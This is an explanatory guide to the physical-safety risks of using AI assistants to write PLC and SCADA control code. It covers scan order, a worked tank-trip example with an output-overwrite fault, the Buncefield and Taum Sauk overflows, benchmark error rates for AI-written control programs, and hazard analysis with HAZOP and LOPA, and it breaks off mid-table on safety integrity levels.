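# Using AI assistants to write industrial control and SCADA programs safely

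## How industrial controllers work and how a programming error causes harm

Industrial control programs open valves, start pumps, drive presses and switch power equipment. They run on small, rugged computers wired to the machinery. Those computers, with the networks and screens around them, are called operational technology (OT). Large language models can now draft control programs from a plain description of what the equipment should do. Here, an "assistant" is such a model, alone or inside an engineering product, that drafts or changes control programs for an engineer. The engineer has good reason to check the draft. When *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 301 programming tasks, more than a quarter of the attempts failed to produce a program that both built and behaved as specified.

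Guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, uses "safety" only for physical safety, meaning the prevention of harm to people or property. The word has the same meaning here. What follows covers only the harm caused when a person or AI assistant writes the wrong logic by mistake. Attackers can also make a controller do harm on purpose, but preventing that is the job of OT security.

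### Controller, control room and safety system

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is the computer nearest the equipment. It runs a stored program that reads measurements from sensors and controls actuators such as valves, motors and circuit breakers. A small machine may run on one PLC with almost no human involvement from minute to minute.

Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) is software that operators use to monitor and command many controllers, often spread along a pipeline or across a water network. It collects readings in a control room, displays them, raises alarms and sends commands back. In an example from the 2023 guide to OT by NIST, the US standards institute, the control centre polls its field sites every 5 or 60 seconds. A PLC typically repeats its whole program 10 to 100 times a second, according to the textbook Engineer on a Disk. Anything that must happen fast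 therefore belongs in the PLC, which must also control the equipment on its own when the link to the control room drops.

Some equipment needs protection that does not depend on the ordinary PLC. A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, controller and actuators, and its only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set threshold. The safe state is the condition equipment should take on a fault or loss of power, and it depends on what the equipment does in the process. A tank's inlet valve should usually close, while a valve feeding cooling water to a hot reactor may need to open. NIST notes that engineers often keep a safety instrumented system independent, so that a failure of ordinary control cannot disable it. Older systems had no connection to the rest of the plant, but some newer designs exchange data with the ordinary controls or combine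 safety and ordinary control in a single device.

Trips and interlocks are two kinds of protective logic found in both ordinary PLCs and safety systems. A trip automatically moves equipment to its safe state when a measurement passes a limit. An interlock blocks an action while a specified condition is unsafe, such as closing a press while its guard is open.

When an operator clicks "fill" on a SCADA screen, the software sends a request to the PLC. The PLC checks the level and opens the valve. The SCADA software later collects the new level and redraws the screen. If the level rises far too high, the safety instrumented system shuts a separate valve, independently of both the PLC and the SCADA software. CISA and ASD's ACSC place PLCs at level 1 of a standard hierarchy, just above the sensors and valves, and expect language models mostly at levels 4 and 5, in the business network. When an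 assistant in the business network drafts a PLC program, that program runs at level 1.

### One scan

A PLC does not wait for events as a phone app does. It runs the same program over and over, and engineers call each pass a scan:

1. The controller copies the state of every input into memory.
2. It runs the program once, from top to bottom, using those copies.
3. It copies the results from memory to the output terminals.
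4. It saves the values that must survive a loss of power.
5. It deals with messages, waits for the next cycle to fall due, and starts again.

Rockwell Automation's *Execution rules* divide the cycle into eight steps, and most of the additional steps handle variables that controllers exchange with each other. If a scan overruns its allotted time, the controller carries on and sets a warning flag, but the program no longer runs in real time. The controllers inside safety systems work in much the same way. Rockwell's *Execution Rules* for one such controller give the same order of reading, executing and writing.

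The order of statements in a scan matters because each statement uses the values that earlier ones left in memory. Chen and colleagues describe a shift register, a row of four bits in which each bit should take its neighbour's old value. GPT-4o wrote one that updated the first bit first, so the new value reached all four bits in a single scan. The program compiled, and its outputs were correct again by the end of the test run.

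The same mechanism explains why the last assignment to an output wins. During step 2 the program changes only a copy of each output. If line 10 sets a valve to closed and line 40 sets it to open, the terminal receives only "open", so line 10 never moves the valve. The industry association PLCopen therefore tells programmers, in its widely used coding rule CP12, to write each output in only one place. ABB's *Detects outputs that are written to more than one location*, which describes an automatic check for this rule, recommends calculating the value in auxiliary variables and assigning it once, at the end of the cycle. The last assignment wins only within a single task. Many PLCs run several tasks at different rates, and ABB warns that an output written from more than one of them has an undefined state.

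Control programs are also hard to judge by eye because variables and function blocks, which are reusable pieces of program with their own memory, keep their values from one scan to the next. After a power cut, ordinary variables return to their starting values, while those the programmer has marked as retained keep theirs. Timers are function blocks too, and the common on-delay timer turns its output on only after its input has been on continuously for a set period. One scan with the input off resets the count to zero. The order of calls also matters, and Chen and colleagues found programs that ran a block before giving it the current scan's inputs, so the block used old ones.

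The standard IEC 61131-3 defines the languages used to program PLCs. Structured Text resembles Pascal, and assistants handle it most naturally because it is plain text. Ladder diagram represents logic as rungs of contacts and coils, modeled on the relay wiring that PLCs replaced. Function block diagram represents logic as boxes joined by signal lines. Sequential function chart arranges a program into steps and the conditions for moving between them, which suits batch processes. Instruction list, a terse language with one operation per line, is not in the current suite in IEC's *Programmable controllers* (2025), but older plants still use it.

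### A tank with a high-level trip

For example, a tank might have one inlet valve that should be open while an operator's signal, `FillRequest`, is on and the measured `Level` is below 80%. A separate switch near the top of the tank provides a second signal, `HighOK`, which is normally TRUE and goes FALSE if the liquid reaches 95% or the wire to the switch breaks. When `HighOK` goes FALSE, a trip must close the valve and keep it closed until someone presses `Reset` while `HighOK` is TRUE again. Closed is the safe state, and a spring shuts the valve whenever the output is FALSE or the power fails.

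In Structured Text, a correct version looks like this:

```
VAR RETAIN
    Tripped    : BOOL;
    ResetPress : R_TRIG;
END_VAR

ResetPress(CLK := Reset);
IF NOT HighOK THEN
    Tripped := TRUE;
ELSIF ResetPress.Q THEN
    Tripped := FALSE;
END_IF;
InletValve := FillRequest AND (Level < 80.0) AND NOT Tripped;
```

`Tripped` is the latch. Any scan with `HighOK` FALSE sets it, and it stays set until someone presses `Reset` while `HighOK` is TRUE. The standard function block `R_TRIG` sets its output `Q` to TRUE for one scan when its input changes from FALSE to TRUE, so a `Reset` button jammed in the pressed position cannot clear the next trip. `RETAIN` preserves the latch through a power cut. Without it, a tank that had tripped and then drained a little would start filling again when the power came back, without anyone pressing anything.

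The last line is the only one that writes to the valve, and `NOT Tripped` in that line is an interlock on opening it.

The example omits a dead band, which a real program would include to keep the valve from repeatedly opening and closing around 80%. If `FillRequest` is still on when the operator presses `Reset`, and the level is below 80%, the valve opens immediately, and the description above does not specify whether that is acceptable. Both protections also rely on the same PLC and valve, so neither helps if the valve jams open. This is why a tank of petrol would have its trip in a separate safety instrumented system.

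### The order fault

Now suppose the programmer, or the assistant, deals with the trip first and with normal filling afterwards. The declarations are the same.

```
ResetPress(CLK := Reset);
IF NOT HighOK THEN
    Tripped := TRUE;
ELSIF ResetPress.Q THEN
    Tripped := FALSE;
END_IF;

IF Tripped THEN
    InletValve := FALSE;                         (* trip: close the valve *)
END_IF;

InletValve := FillRequest AND (Level < 80.0);    (* normal filling *)
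```

The last statement writes to the valve again in the same scan without checking `Tripped`, so it can override the earlier line that closes the valve on a trip. A reader can easily miss this because each statement looks reasonable and the line that closes the valve is there. The program breaks rule CP12, but in almost all daily running it behaves exactly like the correct one. The table assumes that `FillRequest` stays on throughout.

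| Situation | Level reading | HighOK | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal filling | 50% | TRUE | open | open |
| Full enough | 85% | TRUE | closed | closed |
| Too full, transmitter working | 96% | FALSE | closed | closed |
| Switch wire breaks at half full | 50% | FALSE | closed | open |
| Drained after a trip, no reset yet | 70% | TRUE | closed | open |
| Too full, transmitter stuck low | 62% | FALSE | closed | open |

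The obvious acceptance test, shown in the third row, is to raise the tank level to 95% and check that the valve is shut. The faulty program passes this test even though the trip had no effect, because the filling statement had already closed the valve at 80%. The wire break and the drained tank do expose the fault, because the valve is open when it should be shut. But the tank still has room and normal control will stop the filling at 80%, so someone may or may not notice the open valve.

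If the transmitter is stuck at 62%, the program does not detect the liquid passing 80%, so the valve stays open. At 95% the switch works correctly and `HighOK` goes FALSE. The program sets `Tripped` and writes FALSE to the valve's place in memory, but then compares 62 with 80 and overwrites the FALSE with TRUE. This happens on every scan, so the valve remains open and the tank overflows. Meanwhile, a SCADA screen connected to these variables would show the tank at 62% with its trip active.

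A backup trip only matters once something else has already failed, so an error in it can sit for years behind equipment that works.

### Two real overflows

On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot north of London overflowed. Its level gauge had stuck at 03:05, like the transmitter in the example, while filling continued. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, according to the regulator's account (COMAH Competent Authority, *Buncefield*). All three of the tank's high-level alarms took their reading from that gauge, so none sounded. An independent switch higher up should have stopped the flow, but it was not working. Over 250,000 litres escaped before the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. Faulty equipment and poor management caused the accident, not faulty code.

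Three days later, a backup trip failed because of its programming at Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in Missouri that pumps water up to a mountain-top reservoir and later runs it back down through turbines. The pipes holding the reservoir's level sensors had come loose, and by 14 December the sensors were reading about four feet low. Two conductivity probes near the rim served as the backup. In the original code, either probe could stop the pumps. According to the federal energy regulator's investigation, FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), the plant had suffered false trips, apparently from waves, and someone changed the logic so that both probes had to be wet for 60 seconds. The change was a reasonable way to prevent false trips, but it meant that one dead probe could disable the whole backup.

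*Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006) reports that the owner tested the original logic at commissioning in autumn 2004 by immersing the probes, and confirmed that each one stopped the pumps. That December the logic was changed to require both probes to be wet. A year later the water reached only the lower probe, so no trip or alarm followed. An operator in a distant control room stopped the last pump by hand, at a level the display showed as safe. The reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes, and the flood destroyed a park superintendent's house.

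The code was not the only cause. Both probes hung higher than the lowest point of the wall, so even the original logic would have acted only once water was already going over. FERC calculated that a trip triggered by either probe, with a 10-second delay, would have kept back at least 3.6 inches of that water. Hendron and colleagues thought the embankment most likely could not withstand any overtopping, so better logic might not have saved it.

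FERC also describes a second error, found only after the breach. The program for one of the two pumps referred to the probe signal by a name missing the letters "Sw", so it could never have read the signal. The error did no harm because that pump had already stopped on the night of the breach. FERC found no formal procedure for testing code changes, and whoever made a change decided how much to test it.

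### Why this is not ordinary software

A faulty PLC program can cause physical harm, such as a petrol spill from a tank, that restoring the previous program does not undo. This makes the error harder to recover from than a faulty website release, which a company can reverse within minutes by restoring the previous version.

Even a correct command does not stop the equipment at once. A press's heavy ram and the tonnes of liquid moving through a long pipeline take time to stop, and a charged capacitor or a compressed spring can injure someone after the controller has switched everything off. Shortly before the explosion at Buncefield, the flow in the incoming pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. Their screen showed an emergency stop button that nobody had ever connected. The COMAH Competent Authority noted that even a working button might have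 needed several minutes to close the valves. At that flow, a pipeline delivers 15 cubic metres a minute.

Restarting the computer, as one would in an office, may not be possible while a process is running. NIST advises planning OT outages days or weeks ahead, and puts the working life of OT components at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer, against three to five for office computing. Plants last for decades, and the equipment changes physically while the program stays the same. The wall at Taum Sauk stood at 1,599 feet above sea level when it was built in the early 1960s, but by 2004 its lowest section had sunk by two feet. A trip setting is correct only relative to something physical, and no one can detect a physical change by reading the code.

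Testing also carries risks. The most realistic way to test a high-level trip is to overfill the tank, which is what the trip exists to prevent. Engineers therefore simulate the signal or work the switch by hand, and must then return everything to its original state. The independent switch at Buncefield had a lever for routine testing and a padlock to hold the lever in its working position afterwards. The staff who installed the switch thought the padlock was an anti-tamper device and did not fit it, so the periodic tests left the switch effectively inoperable.

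## How often AI-written control code is wrong

The overwritten trip in the tank program is an invented example, but assistants make mistakes of that kind often enough to measure. On small tasks with a clear specification, the average model gets about one program in four wrong, and the best model tested gets about one in six. Some of the wrong programs do not build, so nobody can install them, but the rest build without errors and then run incorrectly. When a program must coordinate several jobs on shared machinery, even the best models tested fail more often than they succeed.

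### How CycleBench judges a program

The most direct measurement comes from CycleBench, the set of 301 Structured Text tasks that Chen and colleagues published in October 2026. Each task gives the model a description of the required behaviour, the names, types and starting values of the inputs and outputs, and any constants such as thresholds or delays. The model returns one complete program or function block.

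The correct outputs come from a reference program withheld from the model. The evaluator starts the reference program and the model's program afresh, gives them the same inputs, advances a simulated clock by the same interval and compares every output after every scan. Any mismatch fails the task. The whole test includes 684 input scenarios and 61,424 scans.

It measures the compilation rate, which is the share of generated programs that build without error, and the execution pass rate, which is the share that also keep the specified inputs and outputs and match the reference on every scan.

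Chen and colleagues took the reference programs mostly from public code on GitHub and from the datasets of two earlier projects. Language models helped draft the requirements and test inputs. Two PLC engineers then reviewed the tasks, corrected some of the reference programs and rejected four tasks. Any error they missed in a reference program counts as the right answer, so a model that wrote correct code for that case would fail. In one task, some inputs send the reference program into an endless loop, but the hidden test scenario avoids those inputs.

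A program can also pass a task and still contain an error that other inputs would expose. The median task has two inputs, two outputs, 29 lines of reference code and a single scenario of 15 scans.

### What the eight models achieved

In the simplest set-up, direct generation, the model answers once and gets no feedback. Across eight models, 84.93% of the programs compiled and 74.63% also passed execution. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, gives the share of compiled programs that failed execution.

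| Model | Compilation rate | Execution pass rate | Failures among programs that built |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.68% | 84.39% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 90.70% | 82.72% | 8.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.04% | 79.73% | 10.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.04% | 78.07% | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o | 84.39% | 72.76% | 13.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 80.40% | 71.10% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 80.07% | 69.77% | 12.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 69.10% | 58.47% | 15.4% |
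| All eight | 84.93% | 74.63% | 12.1% |

The last column, the share of compiled programs that were wrong, matters most for safety because the compiler stops the other failures before they reach any equipment. About one in eight compiled programs was wrong. That share varies much less between models than the compilation rate does. 97% of GPT-5.5's programs compiled, against 84% for the much older GPT-4o, but its failure rate among compiled programs was only about one percentage point lower. Some of the remaining failures may come from faulty references or ambiguous requirements, which no model could overcome.

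Length makes a large difference. Chen and colleagues grouped the tasks by the number of lines in the reference program:

| Lines in the reference | Tasks | Compilation rate | Execution pass rate | Failures among programs that built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20 | 75 | 90.83% | 87.17% | 4.0% |
| 21–40 | 145 | 88.62% | 80.43% | 9.2% |
| 41–80 | 54 | 72.92% | 54.63% | 25.1% |
| Over 80 | 27 | 72.69% | 48.61% | 33.1% |

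All eight models did worse on the longest group of tasks than on the shortest. The longest group has only 27 tasks, so its exact figure is uncertain, but the decline is clear. Even the longest reference has just 170 lines, so most of the tasks are small pieces of what a plant needs, and the overall average measures performance on the easier part of the work.

### Mistakes the compiler does not catch

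Chen and colleagues examined the failures of direct generation in five of the models. The compiler rejected 146 of 1,505 programs, most often for malformed statements or declarations. Another 157 ran to completion but gave wrong outputs, so the compiler missed slightly more failures than it caught.

A reviewer put each of the 157 into one category. The tank examples below are illustrations and do not come from the benchmark.

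| Type of mistake | Programs | What it could look like in the tank program |
|---|---|---|
| Output updates | 43 | The program updates `InletValve` on only some paths, so the valve keeps an old command |
| Arithmetic or boundary logic | 35 | Filling stops above 80% instead of at 80% |
| Timing or call order | 25 | The program reads `ResetPress.Q` before calling the block, so it sees the previous scan's result |
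| Reset or priority | 15 | `Reset` clears the trip while `HighOK` is still FALSE |
| State retention or overwriting | 14 | The trip clears itself when the level drops |
| Edge detection | 13 | A jammed `Reset` button clears every new trip |
| Initialization | 9 | `Tripped` starts as TRUE, so a healthy tank will not fill |
| Numerical precision | 3 | A calculated level differs in the last decimal place |

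A second annotator classified 40 of the failures without seeing the first labels and agreed on 33. Most of the disagreements were between "output updates" and a more specific category, so "output updates", the largest category, is partly a catch-all. The three precision failures may be harmless, because the evaluator requires exact equality.

The reset, retention, edge and initialization mistakes add up to 51, about a third of the total. Trips and interlocks depend on this kind of logic, so an assistant that writes correct code for ordinary filling may still get the protection wrong.

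The shift register from the previous section shows how little it takes. In simplified form, with `D0` as the incoming bit, the correct code works backwards from the last of the four bits:

```
Q3 := Q2;
Q2 := Q1;
Q1 := Q0;
Q0 := D0;
```

GPT-4o wrote the assignments in the opposite order:

```
Q0 := D0;
Q1 := Q0;
Q2 := Q1;
Q3 := Q2;
```

All four bits therefore end up equal to `D0`. The test scenario makes this visible for two scans:

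| Scan | What happens | Correct bits, `Q0` to `Q3` | GPT-4o's bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Set all bits | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | Shift, with `D0` = 0 | 0111 | 0000 |
| 13 | Hold | 0111 | 0000 |
| 14 | Reset all bits | 0000 | 0000 |

Suppose the four bits recorded which positions on a conveyor held a part. In scan 12, the faulty program would lose the records of three parts at once, and an interlock that relied on those bits would treat occupied positions as empty. After the reset two scans later, the bits would no longer show the error.

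### Programs that control a simulated machine

CycleBench plays back a fixed series of inputs, so the program's outputs don't affect what it reads next. On real equipment, opening a valve changes the level, and the program has to respond to the result. To test this, *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected generated programs to simulated machinery. Its 100 tasks cover motion control and material handling, and draw on control relations from industrial projects. Each program ran under several operating conditions, such as a slower or faster gripper, for a total of 473 combinations of task and condition. Six models each wrote every program three times, without tools or a chance to make corrections.

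A typical failure involves a gripper that must hold a workpiece before a lift raises it. The program gives the commands in the right order, but after closing the gripper it waits a fixed time and starts the lift without checking that the gripper is holding the workpiece. If the gripper takes longer than that to close, while still within its specified range, the lift rises without the workpiece.

GPT-5.5 completed the task in 62.65% of cases, the highest rate of the six models. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 61.17%, too close to GPT-5.5 to say which is better, and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 49.19%. GPT-5.5's rate was 84% on both easy tasks, which involve a single function, and medium tasks, which link several functions in one job, but it fell to 24.51% on hard tasks, where independent jobs share equipment. The hard tasks also have many more inputs and outputs, up to 146, so shared equipment may not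 be the only cause of the lower rate. Kim and colleagues also reran the programs with twice the time to finish. No model gained more than 1.34 percentage points, which suggests that most of the failed programs were stuck or wrong rather than just slow.

Kim and colleagues counted safety violations separately. A violation could be two conflicting commands, a prohibited movement or an operation without its interlock. On the hard motion-control tasks, GPT-5.5's programs committed at least one violation in 65.12% of the cases that ran. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs completed the task in 758 cases, but broke a safety constraint in 71 of them. An acceptance test that checked only whether the machine had finished would pass all 71. These violations occurred in a simplified simulator that the researchers have not checked against measurements from physical equipment, so the rates may differ on a real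 machine.

PLCWorld also gives a reason to treat compilation rates with caution. Matiec, the open-source compiler that CycleBench relies on, rejected 31 of PLCWorld's own 100 reference programs because of how they converted or mixed number types. All 31 compiled after small rewrites. Some of the programs that failed to compile in CycleBench may likewise be written in a dialect that another vendor's compiler would accept.

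Neither benchmark covers the strongest models now on sale. PLCWorld tested an August 2024 version of GPT-4o and an April 2026 version of GPT-5.5. GPT-4o completed only 2.18% of cases, largely because most of its programs broke the format rules and never ran. Since GPT-5.5 improved so much on that result in under two years, a first draft from today's best model is probably better than these figures suggest. It is hard to guess how much better, because GPT-5.5's gains over GPT-4o on CycleBench were mainly in producing code that compiles.

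### Diagrams, prompts and whole plants

*Generation of PLC Code using Large Language Models*, a 2026 study from TU Dresden, compared Structured Text and function block diagrams written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3 and Grok V3, after importing them into the programming tool CODESYS. The models could produce working Structured Text for a wide range of control tasks, but their diagrams contained more errors. In the exchange format, a diagram is a long XML file full of cross-references between boxes and lines, and one wrong reference breaks a connection. Prompts with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning raised both the compilation rate and the pass rate.

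*Benchmarking and validation of prompting techniques for AI-assisted industrial PLC programming* compared 21 prompting techniques on 25 industrial use cases. Code in Structured Text scored close to perfect, and code in Instruction List, the older text language, also scored very well. Prompt structure affected correctness more than the choice of model did, which is useful because prompts are easier to change than suppliers.

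But the researchers did not run the programs, leaving that to future work. They scored the code by similarity of wording and by ratings from other language models and expert reviewers. GPT-4o's incorrect shift register contains the same four assignments as the correct one, so a comparison of wording would rate it highly. The instruction-list result is evidence that models can write plausible code in that language, but it is not comparable to CycleBench's execution pass rates.

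*Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher figures for a narrower job at the scale of a plant. The system, developed at ABB, works from a control narrative, the prose document that describes how a plant should behave. Its model picks ready-made function blocks from a library, connects them and fills in their settings, but does not write the code inside them. This removes many sources of error, because in commercial use the blocks come from libraries that engineers have already tested.

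Koziolek and colleagues ran it with GPT-5 on 65 sections from ten realistic but fictional plant descriptions, including a refinery, a desalination plant and a steelworks. The model identified the right control strategy in every section. It got 98.6% of the connections in those strategies right, along with 168 of 173 alarm settings. For the other five settings, it invented a value or missed one that the text specified. If those five errors fell in different sections, one section in 13 had a wrong alarm setting.

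The scores exclude glue logic (the Boolean expressions, timers and arithmetic that join the blocks), which is the part most likely to contain a dangerous mistake and makes up most of an interlock. Koziolek and colleagues did not compare it with the reference diagrams because it can take many valid forms. They also did not simulate the results. When the library made a safety feature awkward to build, such as a check that the level is within a set range before acid may flow, the model sometimes devised its own logic and sometimes left the feature out. The 98.6% is therefore good evidence about how well the model wires up standard control loops, but weak evidence about how well it builds protection.

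*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) notes that commercial PLC copilots lack controlled evaluation datasets, so an engineer choosing one has no comparable error rate to consult.

### What earlier success rates counted

Three older research systems are often mentioned in this field, and their success rates measure different things. LLM4PLC combined a language model with a syntax checker, a model checker (a tool that searches a program's possible behaviours for a forbidden one) and a supervising engineer. According to *Exploring LLM Support for Generating IEC 61131-3 Graphic Language Programs* (2024), this raised the "generation success rate" from 47% to 72%. None of those checks compares the program's outputs with a known-good program's on every scan.

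*AutoPLC* (2024) describes a system that looks up examples for a particular vendor's equipment and uses the compiler's error messages to repair the code it writes. The system cut errors involving undefined names by 72.8–86.9%. The paper counts a program as passing if it compiles, so the faulty tank program would have passed.

Agents4PLC divided the work among several agents and checked the code against formally stated properties. *SemaPLC* (2026) describes a newer system of the same kind and has a benchmark of 117 tasks. A program passes such a benchmark if the listed properties hold, whatever else it does. When Kim and colleagues ran a version of Agents4PLC on a handover task, it wrote a program that released a workpiece only after the receiver confirmed that it had the workpiece. The receiver could not confirm this before the release, so the workpiece never moved. The program passed its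 checks because the system had made the same mistake when it wrote the properties.

Later researchers have tried these methods on common tasks. Chen and colleagues rebuilt all three from public material, without the formal checks. Code from their version of LLM4PLC compiled 90.53% of the time, well above direct generation, but its execution pass rate was 74.42%, no better than direct generation. In PLCWorld, adapted versions of the three systems and SemaPLC, all using GPT-5.5, completed between 52.85% and 63.00% of cases, while GPT-5.5 on its own completed 61.10% in the matching run. The original systems might do better than these reconstructions, but repairing code until it compiles seems to have little effect on what the code does.

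Chen and colleagues' own method, CycleGen, writes five candidate programs and runs tests to choose among them. Its execution pass rate on CycleBench averaged 83.31%. Its best result, 87.71% with GLM-5.2, is the highest they report.

### Are human programmers any better?

An engineer working from the same one-page description would also make mistakes, and an assistant's error rate is hard to judge without knowing how many. None of the PLC studies above measured engineers' error rates. *ChatGPT for PLC/DCS Control Logic Generation* (2023) proposed controlled experiments on how much assistants help control engineers, but left them to later research. Kim and colleagues wrote 72 alternative programs for their own tasks, and all of them succeeded. This shows that the tasks are solvable, but it is weak evidence of how often someone who didn't design them would succeed on the first try.

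Comparisons of AI-written and human-written code exist for general software because public repositories record who wrote each change and what happened to it afterwards. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) compared accepted changes by five AI coding agents with those by people working on the same projects. Within 30 days, 3.68% of the agents' changes needed a later change to correct a specific problem they had introduced, compared with 2.34% of the human changes. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing such a correction were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

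Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, used much of the same data but counted changes that developers undid within 90 days. They undid 11.5% of human changes, 14.5% of those by the agent Devin and only 6.1% of those by OpenAI Codex. The other three agents were close to the human rate. Yet in the first study, Codex's changes needed fixes more often than those of any other agent. Both results can be right, since a project may keep a flawed change and repair it, so any single figure for whether AI code is worse than human code depends on what was counted. Both studies also compare different kinds of work, because people choose which tasks to give each agent.

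For a study by the evaluation group METR (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes as if deciding whether to accept them. The Decoder reports that they would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests. Many of the rejections were for functional errors, where the change did not fix the underlying problem.

Of these results, METR's applies best to control code, because CycleBench and PLCWorld also found that code can pass an automatic check and still fail to do the job. The ratios between agents and people apply poorly, because they describe agents from December 2024 to July 2025 working on public software, mostly in widely used languages on which models have had far more training. The ratios also depend on someone noticing the fault within weeks. At Taum Sauk, the altered trip logic was in place for a year before it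 was needed, so a 90-day study would have recorded that change as a success.

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that three families of models wrote from the same descriptions. The AI versions had about half the lines and half the branches. Shorter code is often better, but many of the branches in a control program deal with a broken wire, a stuck valve or a sensor reading outside its range, and the program works without them until one of those things happens. The study did not test whether assistants leave out such branches in PLC code more often than engineers do.

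### Ten blocks in one project

A real job needs more than one correct block. If an assistant writes ten new function blocks with independent errors at the best reported rate of 87.71% correct, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8771 to the tenth power, or about 27%. The chance is 18% at GPT-5.5's rate for direct generation and 5% at the average rate of the eight models. To have a 90% chance of ten correct blocks, each block would have to be right about 99% of the time.

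Some of those failures are blocks that do not compile, which an engineer would notice at once. Among the blocks that do compile, the figure is 31% instead of 27%.

Errors are probably not independent, however. In the five-model analysis, the 157 wrong programs came from 69 of the 301 tasks. If each model had failed at random at the same overall rate, the failures would have affected about 127 tasks. The models tend to fail on the same tasks, either because those tasks are hard or because their descriptions or references are flawed.

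If difficulty also clusters by project, the chance of getting all ten blocks right changes. Suppose an assistant gets 97.71% of blocks right on half of its projects and 77.71% on the other half, which still averages 87.71%. All ten blocks are right on 79% of the easy projects but only 8% of the hard ones. Overall, 44% of projects have no wrong blocks, instead of 27%, but the errors are concentrated in the hard projects. A good record on simple pumps and tanks would then be a poor reason to check a batch reactor program less carefully. Repeated misunderstandings have a similar effect, because an assistant that takes `HighOK` to mean "level is high" in one block may well do so in the other nine.

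The calculation also assumes that ten correct blocks make a correct program. Even if each block matches its own description, two of them can write to the same valve, or one can read a value that another has not yet updated in that scan. The fall in PLCWorld from 84% on single jobs to under 25% on jobs that share equipment suggests how much can go wrong when blocks are combined. Koziolek and colleagues report that large installations contain hundreds of thousands of block instances. Most come from tested libraries, so the remaining work is largely to connect them correctly.

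## Working out what a wrong program could do

How much care a program needs depends on what happens if it is wrong. A reversed comparison might put a wrong total in a monthly report or make a petrol tank overflow. Before deciding how far to rely on an assistant, an engineer identifies the harm the requested program could cause, works out what else would prevent it, and grades how dependable the remaining protection must be. The engineer can do all of this before anyone writes code.

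### Finding the hazard

Hazard analysis at a process plant usually starts with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). A team of designers, control engineers and operators goes through the plant's drawings one pipe or vessel at a time. They state what should happen there, then combine a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than", with quantities such as flow, level and pressure. For each combination that makes physical sense, the team records what could cause it, what would follow and what safeguards exist.

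Suppose the tank from the first section holds petrol. Three lines of its study might read:

| Deviation | Possible causes | Consequence | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow in | Program never opens the valve; pump is off | Late delivery | Operator notices |
| More level | Transmitter reads low; program leaves the valve open; valve jams; delivery exceeds the free space | Petrol overflows and may ignite | High-level alarm; high-level trip |
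| Liquid other than petrol | Operator selects the wrong line | Spoiled stock | Sampling |

A mistake in the filling program could cause either of the first two, but only the overflow is likely to kill anyone. The program can affect the tank only through its outputs, so the team does not have to guess what the mistake would be. They ask what happens if the valve is open when it should be closed, closed when it should be open, or constantly switching between the two.

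Teams listing the possible causes of an accident tend to miss some. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which British regulators and industry produced after the Buncefield explosion, reports that an official review of early overfill studies found incomplete lists of causes. It recommends listing causes as if no alarm, trip or interlock existed, and covering start-up, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. The people who fill the tank should take part.

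### Counting what else would stop it

Layers of protection analysis (LOPA) turns one line of the study into a rate. It starts with how often something goes wrong, called the initiating event, and multiplies by the probability that each safeguard then fails:

```
rate of harm = rate of initiating event
               × probability that layer 1 fails
               × probability that layer 2 fails ...
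```

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Under the British guidance, a safeguard counts as a layer only if it is independent of the initiating event and of every other layer, if it can prevent the harm by itself, and if someone can keep checking that it works. An extra level sensor with an alarm is therefore only part of a layer, because the operator must also have time to respond and a means of stopping the flow. If the initiating event is a jammed valve, an alarm that tells the operator to close the same valve does not count as a layer.

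For the petrol tank, suppose that the filling control fails dangerously 0.1 times a year, that the operator's response to the alarm fails 1 time in 10, and that the tolerable rate of overfilling is 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 20,000 years. Control and alarm together leave 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 overfills a year. The trip has to do the rest:

```
required probability of failure = (5 × 10⁻⁵) / 0.01 = 5 × 10⁻³
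```

The trip may fail at most once in every 200 times that the tank needs it.

These figures are illustrative, but an engineer could not claim much better ones for the control and the alarm. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* follows IEC 61511, the standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants. It does not let an engineer claim a rate below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour (about 0.09 a year) for ordinary control, even if the plant's own records suggest a lower one. An alarm that reaches the operator through the ordinary control system can reduce the rate at most tenfold.

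The plant's owner must justify the tolerable rate to the regulator, and the programmer does not choose it. In the British guidance, a scenario that kills one person is "broadly acceptable" below 10⁻⁵ a year, but one that kills 11 to 50 people must be below 10⁻⁷. The tolerable rate of overflows can be higher than the tolerable rate of deaths because not every overflow ignites and people are not always nearby.

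The figures also depend on how the plant runs. If a gauge fails at random through the year, but the tank is being filled only a tenth of the time and someone checks the gauge before each delivery, an engineer may count only a tenth of the failures. If the site later doubles its deliveries, the old calculation is wrong, even though the equipment hasn't changed.

### Grading the safety function

The trip is a safety function, meaning that its purpose is to prevent a specific harm. The average probability that it fails when needed is its PFD. Standards group PFDs into safety integrity levels (SILs), each ten times as demanding as the one below:

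| Level | PFD | Failures when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
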